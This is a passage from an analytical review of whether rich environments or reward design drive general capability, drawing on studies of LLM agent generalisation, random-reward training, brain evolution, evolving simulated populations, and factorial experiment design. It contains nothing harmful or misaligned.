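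The table below shows the results for this imitation-trained model. Changes are in percentage points, and the last two columns are averages over the three environments not used in the model's most recent training.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in that environment | Change elsewhere | Change elsewhere with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 | Not tested |
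| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 | −2.5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 | −0.3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 | −5.5 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at the environment it trained in and worse at every other one. Training in richer environments limited this decline but did not produce a more generally capable agent.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to state richness and planning complexity. They measure state richness, or how much information the agent has to process, by the length of the text that describes each state, and planning complexity by the number of steps in an attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop tasks need less planning and ALFWorld has short state descriptions. Realism seems to matter less. Training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle left the model better at SciWorld than training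 in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar tasks.

The model improved most in ALFWorld and least in SciWorld, so it might simply forget more when it learns more. To check this, Liu and colleagues continued training in Sokoban until the gain there was 68.4 points, more than in ALFWorld. The model still did better elsewhere than the one trained in ALFWorld.

The measure of planning is less convincing. A failed attempt counts as 50 steps, the maximum, so the average depends heavily on how often the starting model fails. If the model's success rates in these attempts were close to its test scores, a successful attempt took about 7 steps in Sokoban and about 13 in ALFWorld, even though Sokoban has the higher average. The measure therefore depends on the learner as well as the environment. Four environments are also too few to separate the effects of two properties from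 those of the other differences between the environments, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

A follow-up experiment changed what the agent saw but kept the goals, available actions and rewards the same. In half of the training attempts, the descriptions included irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall or the contents of a shopping page on a monitor. Compared with training without these distractors, the imitation-trained model's total score in the other environments was 7.0% higher after training in ALFWorld, 33.4% higher after WebShop and 5.7% higher after Sokoban. For WebShop, this nearly eliminated the loss.

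Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing the environment while keeping the reward fixed. But the change is superficial, because the best policy ignores the added text. Liu and colleagues suggest that the text made the model rely less on patterns specific to one environment. If so, it helped the model keep abilities it already had, which is different from a rich environment requiring new ones.

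Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, obtained more encouraging results from a similar experiment. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, and a simple grid world called BabyAI. Scores in the other four environments rose by an average of 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger. Gains in the training environment were much larger, reaching 78.62 points for the smaller model in ALFWorld.

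After training on the search engine, the larger model's score in WebShop rose from 28.59 to 47.07, the largest improvement between environments. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar. Afterwards, it searched for the important details and was better at finding them in the results. This suggests that the two environments share a sub-goal, since searching well helps with both answering a question and buying a product.

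Training in one environment can also teach a habit that fails in another. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score in WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on the list. However, the smaller model's score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training, so the environment alone can't explain the fall.

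The order of training also mattered. The larger model scored 15.63 points higher in the crafting game when it trained in BabyAI and then on the search engine than when it trained in the reverse order. The two environments and their rewards were the same in both cases. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI worked better because it gives detailed feedback and the search task gives little, so the agent moved from easier learning to harder.

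In this study, WebShop and BabyAI give dense rewards, while the other three environments give rewards based only on success or failure. Differences between training environments may therefore come partly from their rewards.

Liu and colleagues also used two of these environments, ALFWorld and WebShop, but their results conflict with those of Xi and colleagues. In Liu's experiment, training in ALFWorld lowered the imitation-trained model's success rate in WebShop from 38.3% to 30.5%. In Xi's, the same training environment raised both models' WebShop scores, the larger model's from 28.59 to 34.31. The teams used different starting models and training settings, and it is unclear which of these reversed the effect. But knowing the environment and the reward isn't enough to predict even whether training in one environment will help or hurt performance in another.

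### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Other researchers have kept the problems the same and made the reward meaningless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that some language models became better at mathematics when answers earned points at random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains on MATH500, a standard set of problems, as striking for Qwen-Math, a family of models specialised in mathematics. Several other families did not gain as much, and basic Llama models reliably got worse.

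*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards. The random reward gives 1 point with a probability of one half, whatever the answer. The inverted reward gives points only for wrong answers. The third rewards the model whenever it gives its most common wrong answer.

When a coin toss decides the reward, every policy has the same expected score of half a point per problem, so the reward requires no ability, like the constant reward in the pebble world. If a model improves under random rewards, the cause must be in the training process or the model itself. Such gains are therefore weaker evidence that the reward hardly matters than they first seem.

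Shao and colleagues pointed to *clipping*, a feature of the training algorithm that stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set percentage. If the limit is 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping might therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and Qwen-Math already tends to do mathematics well.

Chen and colleagues tested this by switching off clipping for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model. The model's accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that, under their training settings, it contributed at least 17 times less to the updates than the unclipped signal did. In their experiments, clipping made the model's answers less varied, which helped in some cases and hurt in others.

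### Remembered answers

Another explanation is *contamination*, which means that the test problems were in the pretraining data and the model remembers the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* made this argument about Qwen, and Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence inside the model. They first tested whether several models could complete a test question and answer it correctly when given only its beginning. The Qwen models showed signs of having memorised the questions, but the Llama and OLMo models did not.

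The researchers then measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen-Math gave a higher probability to the correct answers to MATH500, but a lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo gave lower probabilities to both. This is what we would expect if Qwen-Math was learning to retrieve answers without getting better at handling the problems.

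To find where this happened, Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, a few layers at a time. In Qwen-Math, this recovered much of the trained model's accuracy up to layer 20, but the recovery dropped suddenly at layer 21. They found no comparable pattern in Llama. They could also raise or lower Qwen-Math's performance on the contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular connections in these layers.

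Accuracy rose only slightly on LiveMathBench, a set of problems that Yan and colleagues treat as free from leaks, and it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to lay out its solutions in a standard way. Much of the apparent gain in mathematical ability on MATH500 may therefore come from recalling answers the model had already stored.

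Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain gains under random rewards. They found such gains in a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, but not in a smaller Qwen-Math model that may also have been contaminated. On harder competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model's accuracy fluctuated but improved little, while two stronger models improved. However, they say the models from which the improved Llama descended were contaminated on MATH500, so contamination could still explain its gains.

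They propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose a model gives $n$ correct answers in a group of $G$. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a certain total credit, measured relative to the group's average reward. The expected loss of this credit under random rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the expected loss of credit is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The smaller loss helps explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less during training, but not why these models improve. The expected loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given, so on average a random reward does not favour correct answers over wrong ones, however strong the model is.

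It is also unclear how reliable the gains are. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attributed the earlier gains to details of the algorithms and to how researchers had evaluated the models.

### The same rewards for two versions of a model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two published *checkpoints* of OLMo-2, which are copies of the model saved during training. One came from the end of the main stage of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The other came from 5 billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to higher-quality and more task-focused text. The researchers generated the arithmetic test problems themselves, so remembered answers are unlikely to explain all the gains.

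A better model normally also writes better answers to learn from. To remove this difference, the researchers collected one set of responses from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with the same reward for each response. The table shows the checkpoints' accuracy after 500 updates, with 16 runs in each row.

| Responses from | Learner | Accuracy at the start | Best run | Average gain |
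|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Since the problems, responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the learners. This also counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation, because each set contained the same number of rewarded wrong answers for both learners.

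The run that reached 80.0% was an outlier. It gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average, so it accounts for nearly all of the average gain in its row. Finding the best run also requires checking the answers, which provides exactly the information that random rewards leave out. Mao and colleagues therefore base their formal measure on the average of all the runs. The gain of 13.7 points in the last row depends much less on a single lucky run.

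Another experiment used random tokens in place of the arithmetic questions, so there was no problem to solve. It started from a slightly later checkpoint of the model, which answered 20.5% of the real test questions correctly before this training. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5% accuracy. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. The instruction contained no mathematics, but it led the model to produce something like a solution, and training could then strengthen that behaviour by chance.

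The model must already have had most of what it needed to do the arithmetic. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial. For example, training might only make the model produce correct responses more reliably, which would raise its accuracy without it learning any mathematics from the reward.

### Pretraining as a third factor

The effect of accurate rewards also depends on the starting model. Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo-2 checkpoints with rewards for correct answers. These rewards improved accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, but by 79.5 points after about 3.9 trillion. The arithmetic problems and the rule for awarding points were the same, and the later checkpoint had initially solved only 2.5% of the problems. Models with similarly low scores before training can therefore improve by very different amounts. Two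 checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with accurate rewards.

Random rewards had large effects only at some later checkpoints, and those effects were inconsistent. Across twelve checkpoints from the final stage of pretraining, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, earlier training also affected which abilities models kept. They compared the imitation-trained model with one that had not been trained on the expert demonstrations, which covered the other three environments but not Sokoban. After further training in WebShop, the imitation-trained model's score in Sokoban fell by 36.2%, while the other model's rose by 2.4%. After training in Sokoban, the imitation-trained model's score in WebShop fell by only 11.2%, while the other model's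 fell by 56.4%.

These results limit how well the experiments can test Silver and colleagues' argument. Language models that improve with more environments could already read instructions, follow a plan and often do arithmetic before that training. Models that improve under random rewards get no information from the reward, but pretraining had already given them much of the ability that the test measures. Intelligence does not arise from the environment or the reward alone in either case. An experiment with a single starting model can show that one set of environments works better than another for that model, but not how much of the resulting ability comes from the environments.

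A supporter of Silver and colleagues could reply that pretraining is an example of a simple objective producing many abilities. The objective of predicting the next token doesn't include arithmetic or planning, yet models learn some of both, apparently because the text contains so much of them. The analogy is reasonable, but it suggests that the richness of the data matters more than the choice of objective. People also wrote most of that text after they had learned to count, argue and plan, so a model that predicts it can learn from their results. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would have to discover such abilities without those examples, unless its environment contained people who could teach it.

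## Evolution, where no reward is specified

Life on Earth began without the human knowledge that language models have when they start reinforcement learning, and nobody gave it a reward function. All lineages face the same criterion, because traits spread when their carriers leave more descendants, but their environments range from hot springs to forests. This looks like a natural experiment in which the criterion stays constant and the environment varies. If only some lineages become intelligent, the criterion can't explain the difference.

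However, natural selection never applies a different criterion, so comparing species can't show how much the criterion itself matters.

### Cognition and complexity

In 1996 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the *environmental complexity thesis*, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable agents to deal with environmental complexity. The thesis covers only a basic mental tool kit and aims to explain "why the tool kit is there". As a review in Times Higher Education points out, it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how the tool kit works. Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* defends a variation that distinguishes complex behaviour from complex mechanisms. The distinction matters because a few rules can produce an intricate path, as in Simon's example of the ant.

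Complexity alone doesn't make cognition worthwhile, as in the maze with repainted walls. Suppose a fruit is safe with probability $p$ and poisonous otherwise, and an animal gains 1 unit for each correct decision to eat it or leave it. An animal that always makes the same choice gains at most $\max(p, 1-p)$ per fruit on average. An animal that judges by colour is right with probability $q$, but its eyes and nerves use up $c$ units per fruit. Judging by colour is better only if

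$$q - c > \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$, the animal with colour vision gains 0.85 per fruit. That is much better than a fixed choice if half the fruit is poisonous, but worse if only one fruit in ten is. A variable world therefore favours cognition only if it also contains reliable signs and the organism gains more from reading them than it loses by doing so.

### Bacteria and plants

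Bacteria and plants are the most serious difficulty for the thesis that a complex environment demands intelligence. They live on the same planet as people and face the same selection criterion, yet they are extremely successful without brains. Most organisms seem not to need intelligence, even in a world as complex as ours.

A defender of the environment view can reply that species on the same planet live in different environments, because the challenges each one faces depend on its body, size, food, enemies and energy budget. An oak can't walk away from caterpillars, however early it detects them, so a brain would use energy without saving many leaves. A bacterium is smaller than a single nerve cell, so it has no room for a brain. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, likewise describes evolution as branching rather than climbing a ladder, although he asks whether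 some important inventions still fall into a natural order.

This reply could make the thesis untestable. If a biologist judges a niche's complexity by the size of its occupant's brain, no organism could ever count against the thesis. The biologist therefore has to measure the niche first, for example by recording how much conditions vary, how well available signs predict them, and how much energy a nervous system would take. The inequality above then predicts which organisms should benefit from judging by signs, and that prediction can fail.

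In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon (2017) suggests a test of this kind for bacteria. Researchers could use a species' genome and signalling systems to identify bacteria likely to show complex behaviour in a complex niche, then observe whether they do. A positive result would support the thesis and weaken the objection, because an organism without a brain can respond flexibly to its surroundings. Whether such responses count as cognition depends on the definition, and some philosophers reserve the word for organisms that can consider situations other than the present one.

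Keijzer and Arnellos (2017) suggest in *The animal sensorimotor organization* that the thesis may be less suited to explaining how the animal body plan arose than to explaining cognition in animals that already have one. A body that can sense and move quickly has uses for a brain that an oak does not. If so, explaining intelligence also requires explaining how some lineages acquired such bodies.

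The reply preserves Silver and colleagues' first premise only by giving up the idea that the natural world is one rich environment. A pond, for example, may be a rich environment for a heron but a simple one for the algae in it.

### What made human brains large

Human brains have tripled in size since the australopithecines and are almost six times as large as expected for a placental mammal of our size, according to González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so this increase needs an explanation. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, adds that human children, unlike other young apes, grow their brains first and their bodies later, which keeps them small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer.

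Ecological explanations emphasise problems such as finding food, social explanations emphasise cooperation and competition, and cultural explanations emphasise learning from others. Researchers usually test them by looking for correlations across species. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size in primates better than group size did. The same year, Lauren Powell and colleagues also found little evidence that group size predicts brain size, but their results varied between datasets even when the species were the same. Correlations also don't establish the direction of cause, since a large brain may allow a primate to live on scattered fruit rather than result from that diet.

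González-Forero and Gardner used a model to investigate causes. They took empirical estimates of the energy a brain uses, expressed each hypothesis mathematically, and calculated the brain and body sizes it predicts. ZME Science (2018) reports their result as 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups. These percentages describe the mix of challenges under which the model produces a human-sized brain and body, so they don't mean that cooperation accounts for 30% of the brain. *How human brains became so big* (2018) reports that cooperation was associated with smaller brains in the model, probably because individuals could rely on one another's resources.

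González-Forero said that harder ecological problems expanded brains in the model, whereas social demands did not produce human-sized brains. But many animals live in difficult places without brains like ours. He therefore suggested that human brains expanded because of hard ecology combined with culture, which lets people learn skills without discovering them alone.

These hypotheses all credit the environment, which includes other people, but they disagree about which part of it mattered. In the model, the physical part mattered more, whereas in the hide-and-seek experiment new problems came from opponents. Evidence about tools is more mixed. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier cite an analysis in which tool use was related to climate, mobility and the risk of food shortages in societies that gather food, but only to group size in societies that produce food. They suggest that having more technology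 may protect people from variations in their surroundings.

In a later model, published by González-Forero in 2024, hominin brains grew mainly because brain size was genetically correlated with an ovarian trait that selection favoured directly, although a challenging ecology and culture helped produce that correlation. If this is right, brains can expand without direct selection for larger ones. A large brain is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the environment favoured greater intelligence, and it is also unclear how well brain size measures intelligence.

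### Simulated populations without a reward function

Computer simulations let researchers rerun evolution in different worlds. Gupta and colleagues' evolving bodies still competed for a reward the researchers chose. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) removed the reward function.

Their agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. An agent that has collected enough can make a copy of itself. The copy inherits its parent's neural network with small random changes. The network then stays fixed, so no agent learns during its life. The networks have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory. The largest grid has more than a million squares, and populations on it exceeded 60,000.

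In one set of experiments, part of the grid is sea and the rest is beach. Agents that wander ashore usually can't find their way back, so they die of thirst and leave their biomass on the beach. In one run with agents that had no sense of direction, these deaths moved almost all the biomass out of the sea by step 125,000, and the last agent died around step 185,000. When Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents a compass, some began to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water.

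The table gives the results of four runs for each combination, after up to two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues counted a run as showing this long-range foraging if the loose biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak.

| Grid | Foraged inland, with compass | Died out, with compass | Foraged inland, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
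| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The compass made more difference than the size of the world. In a larger set of 192 runs on two of the grids, the rate at which long-range foraging appeared was about 35 times as high with a compass as without one, and about six times as high on the 512 grid as on the 128 grid. The shape of the land mattered too. Agents with a compass foraged inland in all four runs on an island, but in only two around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west always leads off an island, whereas no simple rule like that works around a lake.

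The researchers compared four runs on the 512 grid with 64 runs on the 128 grid, which have the same total area and number of starting agents. Foraging appeared in every large world but was unreliable in the small ones, so the large worlds were not merely behaving like the average of many small ones.

A larger grid may simply give foraging more chances to evolve, without changing what agents must do to survive. A 512 grid has 16 times the area of a 128 grid. If each 128-sized area had an even chance of producing a successful forager, the chance that none did would be 1 in 65,536, and the descendants of a single success could spread over the whole map. Results from the 256 grid fit this explanation. The starting population had no significant effect, because every run soon reached a similar population size, but more plentiful biomass supported larger populations and made foraging more reliable.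 A larger population produces more mutations and is less likely to die out before a useful one appears. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, makes the point about extinction in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026).

Scale therefore seems mainly to have made the behaviour easier to find. Populations on the small beaches also needed it, and most that failed to discover it died out.

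Long-range foraging may also be simpler than it sounds. The agents can sense how much water they carry, so a rule such as walking inland while well supplied and towards the sea when water runs low could be enough. The water level would then serve as a memory, as the lane does in the two-lane maze. A separate experiment gave some agents a view of the squares around them. Those agents moved less, ate more often and killed another agent in about three quarters of their attacks. These skills are useful but still far from planning or language. Walsman doesn't know whether something like an octopus would need an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one.

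### Is reproduction a reward?

One could describe these agents as maximising a reward of 1 point per offspring. Silver and colleagues similarly list reproductive success among a squirrel's possible goals. On that reading, Bejjani and colleagues did give their agents a reward, although they didn't call it one.

The comparison is imperfect because Bejjani's agents, unlike reinforcement learners, receive no numerical reward and don't change during their lives. Counting offspring can also mismeasure an agent's success, since a parent whose ten offspring all starve has no lasting influence on the population. Counting later descendants would fix that, but their number depends on what other agents do. In the sea, for example, drifting ashore is fatal for an agent without a compass. But once thousands have died there, the beach holds most of the food, and an agent that can return from it does very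 well.

Whether to call this a reward is partly a choice of words, but it affects what the experiment can show. The amount of biomass needed to produce a child is a rule of the simulated world, so changing it would change both how the world works and which behaviour succeeds. Even without a reward function, then, the environment has a criterion for success built into it. Comparing grids of different sizes avoids this problem, because the rules of reproduction are the same on all of them.

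### Seasons and the cost of a brain

According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, larger brains evolved because they help animals survive changing conditions. According to the *expensive brain hypothesis*, a lineage can support a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less elsewhere. The two hypotheses can lead to different predictions about seasonal habitats, where an animal has more to cope with but may also have less to eat.

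Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke compared them in a simulation in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*. Each agent lived for 100 steps among ten pieces of food and ten of poison, which it could tell apart by colour. The colours changed with the season, and the number of seasons ranged from one to four. The agents first learned by reinforcement over 1,000 practice lives. The most successful then passed on their network structure and starting weights, but not what they had learned. Each condition had 20 runs of 400 generations.

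Unlike Bejjani's agents, these had an explicit reward of 1 point for food, −1 for poison and −0.01 per step. In half of the experiments, the loss per step grew in proportion to the network's size, so an agent with a network twice the size of those in the first generation lost 2 points over its life instead of 1.

Without the penalty for network size, the number of seasons had no significant effect on network size. With the penalty, networks in the four-season world were smaller than those in worlds with one or two seasons. Agents found less food when there were more seasons, and agents that found less food had smaller networks. Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that their results favour the expensive brain hypothesis.

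The charge affected only the reward, because agents lived for all 100 steps however much energy they lost. The experiment therefore varied the environment and the reward separately, and the seasons seemed to matter under only one of the two rewards. This suggests that the effect of the seasons depended on the reward, though finding a significant effect in one condition and no significant effect in the other doesn't by itself prove that the effects differ.

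It was also a weak test of coping with change. No colour stood for food in one season and poison in another, so an agent could learn up to eight colours and follow the same rule all year. Adding seasons gave agents more colours to learn without increasing their need to adapt. The networks also had no memory, which is one of the main ways a larger brain might help.

Studies of real animals give similar but mixed results. Heesom-Green and colleagues cite work which found that frogs, marsupials and placental mammals in more seasonal habitats often had smaller brains. In birds, large brains were equally likely to evolve in stable and changing habitats. A more variable environment therefore doesn't reliably lead to a larger brain.

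### Rewards that evolve

Evolution shaped the hunger and pain from which animals learn, so an animal's environment can shape its reward, which in turn affects its behaviour.

Around 2010 Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, worked with Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg on what they called the *optimal reward problem*. They separate the internal reward from which an agent learns from the fitness by which an outsider judges its life. The best internal reward is

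$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible internal rewards, $h$ is the history of an agent that learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The average covers the environments the agent might meet and the chance events in them. For an agent with unlimited ability to plan, no internal reward can do better than fitness, but a limited agent may do better with a different reward.

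For example, suppose an animal's fitness is the fat it stores in 100 steps. At each step, it can eat a berry for 1 unit of fat, pick up a stone, or use a stone to open a nut for 10 units, which breaks the stone. It always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. If its only reward is fat, it never picks up a stone and ends with 100 units. If it also gets a reward of 2 for every stone it picks up, it alternates between stones and nuts and ends with 500 units.

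An animal that could plan ahead would open the nuts even if it had no liking for stones. In a valley without nuts, a short-sighted animal that liked stones would collect them forever and never eat. The best reward therefore depends on both the environment and the learner's limits.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) simulated a population that revises its own rewards. Small round creatures eat plants, mate and learn by reinforcement. At first they receive 1 point per offspring, 0.3 per unit of food and 0.3 per coin collected. The coins have no use, like the pebbles in Silver and colleagues' example.

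In a preliminary test, Bailey kept the creatures' behaviour fixed and varied the supply of coins. Up to 30 new coins every 10 seconds did not affect the population's survival, but at 50 or more the population always collapsed, because the creatures spent so much time on coins that they neglected food and reproduction. The reward for coins was the same throughout, so whether it harmed the population depended on how many coins the environment supplied.

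Bailey then increased the supply gradually. Populations that kept learning lasted about 50% longer than those with fixed behaviour, but they died out too. They did not discover in time that collecting fewer coins would earn them more reward in the long run, since an early death took away a point and ended their chances to eat and reproduce.

In another version, mothers passed on modified rewards. Each creature inherited an expectation of how much it would earn from coins by a given age. A mother that had earned more than expected gave her offspring a higher reward for coins, and one that had earned less gave them a lower reward. Creatures that spent their time on coins had fewer offspring, so the lower rewards spread. These populations survived even when more than 250 coins appeared every 10 seconds. They still picked up nearby coins but no longer left food or mates to get them.

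The reward for the coins rose to its maximum when they supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, and fell almost to zero when they were poisonous. In a further test, creatures that had never seen such objects started with a reward of only 0.001 for them. They came to value the helpful objects and continued to ignore the useless ones.

The method did not always work. When the creatures' bodies could evolve as well, the population grew under the slower increase in coins but died out under the faster one. Bailey presents representative runs, so it is unclear how often the method would fail if repeated. The creatures could change only the weights on a list of rewards that Bailey had written, and the penalty for pain was fixed. The environment therefore determined only which rewards on that list became valuable.

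## How an experiment could separate environment from objective

Luo and colleagues argue that progress in reinforcement learning has come from increasingly complex environments as well as better methods. But they also describe how rewards changed over the same period, from frequent, hand-designed hints to rare signals and human preferences, so we can't tell from this history which change mattered more. XLand has the same problem, because its worlds and goals varied together. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the relationship between environments and capabilities as something researchers still have to establish. To separate the two influences, an experimenter has to combine every environment with every reward.

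### Crossing worlds with rewards

Statisticians call an experiment that tests every combination of two or more factors a *factorial design*. For this question, it could work as follows:

1. Choose several worlds that differ in what they demand, and several rewards that an agent could earn in any of them.
2. Train a separate agent for every combination. Three worlds and four rewards make twelve combinations, or *cells*.
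3. Give every agent the same learning algorithm, network, number of steps and number of updates.
4. Repeat each cell with many random seeds, which determine the chance events in training. Use the same list of seeds and starting weights in every cell.
5. Test every agent on the same transfer battery, a fixed set of unseen tasks chosen before training begins.

The last step is necessary because returns under different rewards are not comparable. A pebble collector may earn 940 points and a tea maker 1 point, but this doesn't make the pebble collector more capable. Dividing each return by the highest possible return for that reward doesn't fix this, since an agent can get 100% of an easy reward without any skill.

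An agent that has only collected pebbles cannot know that a new task is about stacking boxes. The experimenter should therefore give every agent, including a previously untrained one for comparison, the same short training on each task in the battery before scoring the agent on that task.

The battery also shouldn't favour one of the training worlds. Xi and colleagues found that the benefit of training in one environment depended heavily on which other environment they tested. After training in BabyAI, their larger model scored 3.23 points lower on average in the other four environments. A battery built around BabyAI could therefore rank the same training environments differently from one built around those four.

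### A worked example

Suppose there are two worlds and two rewards, and each agent's score is the percentage of the battery it solves. These scores are invented:

| | Pebble reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple world | 20 | 24 |
| Rich world | 50 | 70 |

Each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the environment, an effect of the reward and an interaction:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + e_i + r_j + (er)_{ij}$$

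The overall average is 41. The simple world averages 22 and the rich one 60, so the environment effect is −19 in the simple world and +19 in the rich one. The pebble reward averages 35 and the second reward 47, so the reward effect is −6 for the pebble reward and +6 for the second. The remaining 4 points in each cell are the interaction. In the rich world with the second reward, for example, $41 + 19 + 6 + 4 = 70$.

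Each effect's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of the squares. The squares are 361, 36 and 16, which add up to 413, so the environment accounts for about 87% of the variance, the reward for 9% and the interaction for 4%.

The environment's seemingly clear advantage depends on which rewards and worlds the experimenter chose. In the second row of the next table, a constant reward replaces the second reward. Agents trained on it learn nothing useful and score 5 in either world. The third row restores the original rewards but replaces the simple world with another rich one.

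| Comparison | First world: pebbles, other reward | Second world: pebbles, other reward | Environment | Reward | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and rich worlds, two useful rewards | 20, 24 | 50, 70 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Simple and rich worlds, one reward constant | 20, 5 | 50, 5 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Two rich worlds, two useful rewards | 48, 66 | 50, 70 | 2% | 97% | Under 1% |

The rich world, the pebble reward and the learner are the same in all three rows. So no one can say which factor drives intelligence without specifying the range of environments and the range of rewards. Someone who compares a corridor with a planet will find that the environment matters most, but is likely to credit the reward when comparing a constant reward with a well-designed one.

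Shares of variance also shift in real experiments. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides the variance in agents' performance among the task, the algorithm's settings, the training seed and the test episode. On tasks with continuous movement, differences between tasks accounted for about 75% of the variance with one family of algorithms but 24% to 45% with another. When the analysis included only the best quarter of settings, the share due to settings fell and the shares due to seeds and episodes rose. The shares therefore depend on the learner too. Each task in this analysis also combines an environment with a reward, so the task's share does not separate their effects.

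An experimenter should therefore choose the worlds and rewards before seeing any results, explain what they are meant to represent, and report the effects in points as well as shares. To test Silver and colleagues' claim, the rewards might be practical goals that people actually give to agents. If the claim is right, agents in the rich world should outperform those in the simple one under nearly all of these rewards, and changing the reward within the rich world should make little difference. It would count against the claim if the choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of world. The opposing view is that only a carefully built reward produces general ability. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would refute that view if it did about as well on the battery as agents with carefully built rewards.

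An experiment that tests rewards in only one environment can miss an interaction between reward and environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a small grid world where the values of a reward function learned from examples differed substantially from those of the true reward, yet agents trained on either one earned almost identical returns. The paper also describes a case in which the behaviour that a learned reward favours would earn nothing in a new environment.

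### How many runs

Agents trained in the same way can turn out very differently. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows 30 agents with the same algorithm in a simple maze, and the best and worst of them are far apart. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which tests agents in a grid-based version of XLand, gives a formula for the number of seeds needed to detect a true difference of $\delta$ four times out of five:

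$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

$V$ is the variance of the comparison for a single seed. Suppose that scores in the worked example have a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, and that the runs are independent. For the average effect of the reward, which is 12 points, $V$ is 100 and each cell needs 6 seeds. The second reward adds 20 points in the rich world and 4 in the simple one, so the interaction is 16 points. Its variance is the sum of the variances of all four cells, so $V$ is 400 and each cell needs 13 seeds. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many seeds as detecting an average effect of the same size.

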